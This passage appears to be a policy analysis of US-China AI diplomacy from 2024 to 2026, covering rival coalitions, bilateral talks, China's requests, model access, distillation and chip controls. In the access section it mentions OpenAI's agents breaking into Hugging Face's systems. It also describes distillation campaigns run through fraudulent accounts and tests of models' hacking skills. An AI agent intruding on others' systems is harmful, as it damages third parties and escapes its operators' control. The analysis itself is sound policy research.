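Pax Silica chooses members mainly for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. In return, members get help buying American AI products. WAICO has a different appeal because countries without chip factories or large investment funds can still join. The two coalitions therefore compete less directly than their launches suggest, although many countries outside both would like help from either.

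On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Its text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), combines mutual access to new technologies with joint protection of sensitive ones. Tseng (2026) notes in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the declaration refers to "hostile actors" but does not mention China. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded the next day that AI was a "shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings".

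Even governments friendly to the United States can object to being treated as recipients. In January 2025, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. India, Singapore and the UAE were in the second tier and, according to the Atlantic Council, objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule. If countries with no frontier developers to match America's objected to the second tier, China would hardly welcome an offer of older models in exchange for inspections.

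China may still accept useful offers from the United States. It bought American reactors in 2007 while building its own in Pakistan, without being seen as an aid recipient. Chinese officials can describe a purchase as ordinary trade and an exchange as a deal between equals. China's diplomatic position is an obstacle mainly when an offer is presented as aid, or when its conditions apply to China but not to the United States.

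### Could the two countries provide AI together?

A joint offer by Washington and Beijing to provide developing countries with models, training and some computing power would avoid this problem. Each would test the systems it supplied for certain dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and would show the other how it did so. China would accept a safety commitment, but as a supplier with the same duties as the United States. Eisenhower similarly wanted the Soviet Union to contribute to his nuclear bank.

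Offering China American recognition of its role as an AI provider is hypothetical, but it does better in the earlier formula than offering model access. China cannot produce that recognition itself, so it would get little of it without a deal. If the United States withdrew, the damage would be limited because China could continue its own programmes. Testing the models it provides to others would also be a smaller concession for China than limiting the models it trains.

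It is uncertain how much Chinese leaders would value the recognition from a joint programme. They have cared about equal status before, as in the 1985 dispute over nuclear safeguards. But a country that provides benefits alone gets all the credit. China already has WAICO, and a joint programme could make it look like one of two rich suppliers instead of a leader of the Global South.

Conditions on recipients would be another difficulty. Tehran Times describes the WAICO agreement as open to countries regardless of their political systems or values, and China has long presented its aid as free of political demands. Some governments would resent it if the world's two largest AI powers both required them to protect powerful models from theft, even though this is not a political demand in the same sense. They could repeat China's own complaints about monopolies.

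China could probably manage this if the rules came through the UN. In the 2024 plan, China supports a common system for assessing AI risks within the UN framework, provided the system takes account of developing countries' interests. The exception for sensitive technology in the 2025 plan would also let China withhold some things without abandoning its stated principles.

### Why would Washington resist?

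American officials would first ask why they should help a competitor win customers. The Trump administration wants other countries to buy complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. The Atlantic Council found that even companies from partner countries appeared ineligible to join the groups of firms that assemble these packages. A Chinese company has little prospect of joining if a Japanese one cannot.

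Security is a more serious objection. Jointly run data centres could give Chinese companies access to American chips, and the two sides' engineers might learn more about each other's systems than their governments wanted. On the day of the November declaration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in third countries. Joint provision of computing power would immediately conflict with that rule.

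Doing it through WAICO would be even harder, because Russia and Iran are members. At the Beijing meeting, according to Tehran Times, the Iranian diplomat blamed American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school. An American president would have to explain to Congress why the United States was paying to belong to an organisation alongside Russia and Iran. Joining would also strengthen an institution that the United States did not design.

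There is still an argument for trying. China will supply other countries even if the United States refuses to take part, so refusing would not prevent the competition. Solarz made much the same point about China's nuclear exports in 1985. By taking part, the United States could gain some influence over the safety of the systems China supplies. It would have to weigh this against the markets and influence it might lose, and at present it seems to give the markets much more weight.

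A joint project could start with harmless work such as flood warnings or crop forecasts. The United States would lose little if the project slightly improved China's reputation. But China has already promised MAZU to 30 countries and does not need American permission to deliver it, so it would have no reason to make a safety commitment in return.

A more promising version would have the United States and China keep competing for customers while following the same safety rules for what they supply. Nuclear exporters, including China, do this in the Zangger Committee. Washington would not have to endorse WAICO, and China would take part as a supplier. But the nuclear rules depend on a list of goods that exporters can track. With AI, the two countries would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to supply, and do so before a company publishes them.

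## What have Chinese negotiators asked for in AI talks?

In talks and public statements since 2024, Chinese officials have asked the United States to lift export controls, treat China as an equal and keep relations predictable. They have also called for global AI rules made through the United Nations. In the published accounts, they do not ask for cheap access to American models or a share of AI income, the benefits most benefit-sharing proposals would offer. China has accepted a modest measure against AI risks three times, though neither government announced any AI benefit in return.

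### Geneva, May 2024

The talks grew out of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at the meeting about wanting an emergency channel for AI. China's interest in such a channel therefore came before any American offer.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan) reports that the US National Security Council said its envoys had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI" by China and others. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure".

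Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper did not name its sources, so this account may mostly reflect how the Americans saw the meeting.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later offered two explanations. One is that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Their suspicion is understandable, because a limit agreed while the United States is ahead could preserve its lead. The other is that Beijing was much less preoccupied than Washington with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Warnings about losing control of such systems therefore seemed abstract to Chinese officials.

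If Chinese officials fear a trap, offering a benefit may make them more suspicious, and they would probably care more about whether the limit also binds the United States. If they find the danger abstract, evidence of actual accidents would do more to persuade them than a benefit would.

The choice of delegates probably mattered too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats with a long-standing complaint about export controls would naturally raise it, and they may have had little to say about how AI systems fail.

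### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The agreement on human control of nuclear weapons came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Peru. The Los Angeles Times describes it broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, describes it more narrowly, as requiring that humans make the decision to use the weapons. The narrower version would still let both armed forces use AI to detect a missile launch or analyse a warning.

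China did not get relief from export controls in return. The Biden administration expanded its restrictions on chip technology and equipment around the same time, and many observers saw the Chinese curbs on mineral exports that followed in December 2024 as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The most likely reason China agreed is that it gave up very little. A leader who has no intention of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons loses nothing by promising not to, and benefits from the same promise by the other side. Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal" and said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but he found them uninterested.

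### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking computer systems that the company restricted access. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in mid-May.

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. He called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together to develop and govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo described China as an equal with a shared responsibility and did not mention any technology it needs from Washington.

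For Beijing, the AI dialogue was also part of a larger effort to stabilize relations with Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit refers to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". But Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima (2026) interprets the Chinese statement as an effort by Xi to make dealings with Washington more predictable during and after Trump's presidency.

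If that interpretation is right, China benefits from regular AI talks even when they produce little, because the talks give both governments another reason to keep relations steady. China would then not need a separate reward for attending.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw Washington's interest in an AI summit as a sign of weakness, and thought it came from fear of losing the race. They expected more controls anyway, and thought these would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Officials who believed this would have little reason to make concessions in return for relief from them.

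### The September texts, line by line

China and the United States held the first round of their new AI dialogue in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the talks took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them. Both men also handled the tariff talks, so either side could easily link AI to trade.

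At the summit, Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's account, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) includes the Chinese foreign ministry's wording.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
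| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two versions are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short report of the outcome.

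Both governments mention benefits only as a subject for discussion. Neither promises to share any, and neither mentions export controls or access to models.

The agreement also leaves unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested to VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for warning each other.

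Chinese and US officials' statements afterwards showed that they disagreed over who should make AI rules. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China wanted the UN as the "main channel" and a "fair and equitable" global system, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

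Guo also said relations should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The American fact sheet from May included only fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials often use "respect" to mean accepting China's political system and its right to develop, so the missing word may have mattered to them, although diplomatic drafts also differ for routine reasons.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out American aims for the next stage in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

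At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, with wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Three days later Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that cooperation should extend to AI. He also objected to politicising relations and stretching the idea of security too far, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*. The two Chinese officials talked mainly about how the United States should treat China, whereas Bessent had described specific safety measures.

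Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

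Beijing may therefore have accepted a general principle that Bessent then described as firmer. Even his version is loose, because human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation in advance or confirms every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. A single report, from UDN, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. The Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month in a photo caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri, published on 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit. The presidents' conversation was therefore probably not the planned round. If officials did meet on the 27th, Bessent's speech is the best guide to what they intended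 to discuss, but it does not show what they covered.

### Five kinds of request

**Lifting export controls** is the most persistent request. Chinese officials raised it in Geneva in 2024, and on 4 December 2026 Guo was still attacking the "abuse of export controls" and warning against a "technological iron curtain", according to A News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). It is also the request that would most directly benefit Chinese AI companies. But China does not appear to object to export controls in principle, since A News also reports that Beijing has proposed its own on Chinese AI tools that can hack or are trained on sensitive data.

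**Equal status** appears in phrases such as "two leading AI powers" and in the demand for reciprocity. The United States can grant some of it by holding talks as equals, as it did in 2026. A commitment that applied only to China would undo that equality, even with generous benefits.

China's wish for **a role in making the rules** is harder to satisfy because it wants the UN to be central, and the Trump administration rejects global regulation. But UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範* reports that Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated for safety and would work together on sensible rules. He may be willing to write rules with China but not to let an international body enforce them.

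China reached an agreement with a more willing partner, the Netherlands, the same month. After talks in Beijing on 25 November, the two foreign ministers issued a statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. They also agreed that it was important to keep discussing semiconductors. El Balad, an Egyptian outlet relaying the South China Morning Post, adds that the statement called for continued dialogue on export controls. This subject matters a great deal to China because ASML is based in the Netherlands. The Dutch did not promise to lift any controls, but China got several of its main concerns into one agreed text.

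There is less evidence that China has asked for **non-interference**. In the published accounts of the talks, no Chinese official asks the United States to promise not to interfere in how China governs AI at home. Wang's complaint about overstretching security, the repeated calls for respect, and the emphasis on sovereignty in China's earlier AI policy texts hint at such a request. The subject could become urgent if Washington proposed inspections of Chinese laboratories.

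**Stable relations** may matter more to Xi than anything specific to AI. American AI officials cannot provide stability on their own, because it also depends on tariffs, Taiwan and the next president. They also cannot offer it in exchange for a particular safety rule, because that would imply a threat to destabilize relations if China refused, and the threat itself would make relations less stable.

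Most of these requests would require the United States to change its own conduct. Offering China more model access or training would not satisfy any of them. But Brookings lists China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue needs to address, so that access could still be negotiated.

### What China accepted without a benefit

The nuclear statement, the incident channel and the military understanding each apply to both countries, require little of them and leave China free to train whatever models it likes. None came with a published promise of technology or money. China agreed to the military understanding even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on chips and rented computing power earlier the same week, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. If China had been demanding relief from export controls as a condition of any cooperation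 on AI, it would probably have refused.

China gave up almost nothing by making these commitments and may have benefited from them, so C in the earlier formula was close to zero or negative. Chinese officials do not need a reward for setting up a line on which Washington could explain that a cyberattack on a Chinese hospital was an accident. This is good evidence that narrow, reciprocal risk measures do not need inducements. It is much weaker evidence about commitments to stop training a model, delay its release or admit inspectors, since these could cost Chinese companies money and put them further behind.

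China may also have received something outside AI. ifeng reported that Bessent's list of recent achievements included new councils on trade and investment and a framework for reciprocal tariff cuts covering $30 billion. Neither government publicly linked these to the AI measures, but the first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks, and negotiators could have linked the two without announcing it.

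Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States needed realistic expectations for its AI diplomacy with China. The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and uses that to win concessions. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration as examples of agreements that Washington came to regret. The AI measures so far do not fit that pattern, but they are not much of a test, because China has little reason to bargain hard over measures as small as a telephone line.

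### Whose requests are these?

All of this evidence comes from public statements, press reports and later recollections, mostly American. A spokesman can regularly condemn export controls even if no official has decided what China would give up to end them. Negotiators may also privately request things they would be embarrassed to ask for in public, such as access to a particular American system.

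China's foreign ministry talks about the UN and respect, while the trade officials who took part in the first dialogue deal with tariffs and supply chains. Neither can speak fully for the security agencies, which would have to decide how much to tell Washington about a Chinese AI accident.

Huang Jing of Shanghai International Studies University, quoted by El Balad, said that armies were already using AI and that dialogue was necessary to keep its military use from getting out of control worldwide. He was commenting on the Dutch statement, but his reasoning applies to any military power. His comment is limited evidence that at least some Chinese experts want risk measures for their own sake.

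Other academic work follows the official position very closely. The introduction to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, repeats Guo's statement about the two AI powers almost word for word. CISS has held unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since October 2019. Participants may speak more freely in private, but there is little sign in their published work of where they disagree with the government.

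Foreign specialists disagree about what China's leaders want from AI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy, and that the Chinese believe there are several races rather than one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described American suspicions that this focus could be cover for a secret AGI programme. A government that mainly wants useful AI in factories could accept a limit on frontier models more easily than one trying to build AGI first. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, quoted by VOA, that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief would make its leaders reluctant to accept a limit, whichever goal they have.

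Chinese laboratories may have different priorities. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that the heads of leading laboratories had complained openly about a lack of computing power. Some have said they may never catch their American competitors. The laboratories would probably value a shipment of advanced chips far more than equal status or a larger role for the UN, but they do not negotiate with Washington.

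## Would access to American AI models be worth anything to China?

Access to American AI models would be worth something to China, but most of its value would disappear within months. Chinese developers usually match a new American model about half a year after its release, and they publish many of their own models for anyone to download. American companies accuse some Chinese developers of using fake accounts to access American models, mainly to collect training data, which an American offer would almost certainly prohibit.

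### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual estimate that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from many tests into one capability score, then checks how much earlier an American model reached the same score as a Chinese one. Seven months is the average since 2023, but the lag has varied between four and 14 months.

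Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models lagged closed ones (those that developers keep on their own servers) by four months in early 2026. This is a rough guide to China's lag behind the United States, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4. The margins of error are several points wide, so small differences between models mean little.

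Both estimates count only publicly available models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the gap. The estimates also don't account for each side's computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk, so they can run far more experiments even when the published models look similar.

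The gap in hacking skills may be different. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as an American model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show what Chinese or American models could do against a well-protected target. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

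Measuring the lag in months also hides how much a new generation of models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3, released in July, did so in none.

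Chinese readers often see a much smaller gap reported. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, more than a quarter lower. That index had changed its method, so it is unclear from these scores whether the gap has grown since the summer.

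These percentages depend heavily on the test, as scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) show. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| High school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
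| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Turning a software flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models score close to full marks in science and mathematics, so those tests show little difference between them. The difference is large in long programming tasks and hacking. PortBench is also private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

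A Chinese company therefore has little reason to want an American model for answering customers' questions, but more reason to want one for writing and repairing large programs.

All of these lags measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long China will take to reach today's American level. The value of access depends on that catch-up time, which nobody can observe yet. It could be longer than seven months if Chinese developers run short of compute.

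### China as a supplier of models

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most Chinese AI companies release their best models as open weights, which users can adapt and run without sending data to the developer. Exceptions include Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which customers can reach only through an API.

CAISI judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. A government in Africa or Latin America that wants to run a strong model on its own computers is therefore likely to choose a Chinese one. CAISI has also linked DeepSeek's products to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that Chinese firms have begun to out-compete Western ones in open-weight models, though he suspects that Kimi K3's test scores overstate its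 ability.

Releasing models openly gives China influence but little control. Beijing could not threaten to withdraw GLM-5.2 from a country that had already downloaded it. Releasing models openly also brings in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to an estimate by 80,000 Hours.

An American offer would be worth much to China only if it provided the extra capability of the newest closed models, because a year-old American model would compete with free Chinese ones.

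### What does distillation reveal about Chinese demand?

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

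In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had disguised where their requests came from. Anthropic accused Alibaba too in June (Osmonbekov, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, an Alibaba campaign disclosed in September involved 151 million exchanges, mostly about software engineering and other long tasks.

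The companies treat this as a breach of contract, as Helen Toner told the US Senate (Toner, 2026). Export controls do not cover it. A White House memo in April accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" but, according to the Los Angeles Times, did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them.

Ahmed reports that Chinese laboratories dispute the American account. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai instead criticises the American companies' response. It points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about Chinese competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded to advance safety research, although this was not part of the forum's stated agenda. Chinese officials who share that view may suspect that other American safety proposals also serve to protect American companies.

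Counts of exchanges don't measure how much Chinese companies learned from the models, and the accusers are their commercial rivals. The best available estimate of the benefit, described by ChinaTalk, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank. Given the difference in computing power, IFP would expect American models to be about 13 months ahead. Based partly on published experiments with a DeepSeek model, it estimates that distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap. The evidence is thin, but if the estimate is roughly right, unauthorised access has been worth a great deal to Chinese laboratories.

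Chinese developers can learn some things from American companies without access to their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge spreads as researchers change jobs, talk to one another and rebuild inventions from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

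American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which are useful for training models to program.

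If the measures work, access would be a stronger inducement, because Chinese companies could no longer take it for themselves. The United States could sell them a licence to distil, but that would hand over up to half of the lead IFP expects American computing power to produce and come close to power sharing. An offer that banned distillation would be safer for Washington but much less attractive to Chinese laboratories.

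Daniel Remler described despair over Mythos among Chinese technologists, but this is weaker evidence of demand. They may want to build their own equivalent more than they want to rent an American model.

### Ordinary commercial access

The leading American developers do not serve mainland China, so Washington could encourage them to open their services there. Chinese software companies would gain better programming tools, and researchers could use the models without breaking the rules.

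People in China can already get much of what access to American models would offer. Chinese models are good enough for many purposes and often far cheaper. At advertised prices, one run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. ChinaTalk describes a large grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through computers abroad. Some resellers also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data.

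Legal access would be more reliable than the grey market, but it could still end suddenly. In June 2026, foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models was suspended. Because the suspension was based on nationality, customers could not have avoided it by following the rules. A Chinese bank that had built its software around Claude would have to plan for losing access in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

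A careful company could limit the damage by keeping a Chinese model ready as a replacement. That would cost money and reduce Washington's leverage. Beijing might also dislike the offer because every customer who switched to an American service would be a loss to the Chinese developers it is trying to build up.

### Supervised access to the strongest models

The United States could offer China approved access to a model as capable as Mythos, with American staff or software monitoring for misuse. Chinese companies cannot easily buy such access from a reseller. Chinese scientists might use the model for drug research or difficult programming, and they would benefit on tasks where American models are far ahead.

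Access to American models would not stay valuable to China for long. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Mythos within months, and negotiations could easily take up much of that time. The current AI dialogue took about four months to get from the leaders' agreement to a first meeting, which is more than half of a seven-month lead.

A promise of access to each new generation of models would solve this problem, but China would have to trust several American administrations and companies to keep renewing it. They would have the strongest reason to refuse when a new model was most valuable, so in the earlier formula, p would fall while V stayed high.

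Supervision also creates a risk for the recipient. An American company that checks requests for misuse can read them, so it might learn about a Chinese laboratory's unpublished research or weaknesses in a Chinese bank's software. This risk would be greatest for users working on the most important problems. Without supervision, the United States would risk users distilling its models or using them to help with cyberattacks. Access for safety researchers running joint tests is easier to arrange because they don't need to reveal commercial secrets.

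### Model weights

If the United States delivered the weights of a closed model, China could use them as freely as those of an open-weight model. Washington could not take them back, so they would do little to make China dependent on the United States.

The weights of older American models, however, would be worth very little to China. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 151.6 of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released eight months later. If OpenAI had offered Beijing GPT-5's weights in April 2026, Chinese officials could already have downloaded a model about as good from Moonshot. American open-weight models have not given China anything better either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 in August 2025, five points below a model that Alibaba had published the month before.

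The newest weights would be valuable to China, but the United States could not control what China did with them. Users can remove a model's safeguards once they hold the weights, and the Chinese army could use the same copy that a hospital uses. China would also need enough chips to run a large model for many users. By handing over the weights, Washington would be sharing power, and it is hard to imagine a president agreeing to that in return for a promise to test models before release.

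### Is early defensive access an exception?

A model that can find flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them before attackers exploit them. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, because dangerous skills that only a few companies control today may be freely available a few months later. Anyone without access to the strongest closed models loses that time. The United States could give Chinese hospitals, banks or power companies some of that time by letting them use a restricted tool that looks for flaws in their own software.

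This offer avoids several problems with the others. Early access is useful even though China will have an equally good model in six months, because the purpose is to finish the repairs before then. Each new generation of models creates a new need for early access. China would also depend little on the United States, since repaired flaws stay repaired even if the United States later ends the programme. The United States might benefit too, because criminals who take over badly protected computers in China can use them to attack Americans.

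China has substitutes for American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. A Chinese hospital could use the same model. But a defender using GLM-5.2 might miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger model would find, and ExploitBench results suggest the difference could be large.

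Much of the benefit would also reach China without a deal. If an American company uses its best model to find a flaw in a popular browser, the browser's developer will normally repair it for users everywhere. But attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw before users receive the repair. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the developers had published the corrected code but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Early warning would help Chinese organisations protect themselves during that interval, although faster updates for everyone would help them too.

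The strongest case for special access is therefore for software that only China uses, such as the control systems of its power grid. Trust would also be hardest to establish there, because Chinese engineers would have to show the code to an American model, and any list of flaws it produced would show ways to attack the grid. Running the model on isolated computers in China would protect the code, but the United States would have to deliver the weights and find a way to stop users from turning the model against American networks.

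Early defensive access keeps its value better than the other forms, but only for organisations willing to use it, and probably not for the most sensitive systems. A modest version could cover civilian software, such as hospital systems, and require both countries to warn each other about serious flaws their models discover. China might accept that, but it would be unlikely to stop training a frontier model in exchange for a few months' head start on fixing such software.

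## Does China still want American chips and chipmaking equipment?

Chinese AI companies badly want American chips, but their government has kept them from buying most of the ones the United States was willing to sell. Chinese officials probably value chipmaking equipment more, since it would help Chinese factories make their own chips. This preference is an inference, because no American government has offered China the best equipment since the controls began.

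### What do the controls restrict?

**Finished AI chips** do the calculations, and developers link thousands of them to train a frontier model. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's latest chip in mid-2026, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

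Huawei's output is small too. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026) gives a production target of about 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If each has an eighth to a fifth of the power of a B300, that is equivalent to 75,000 to 120,000 B300s, which is within IFP's range.

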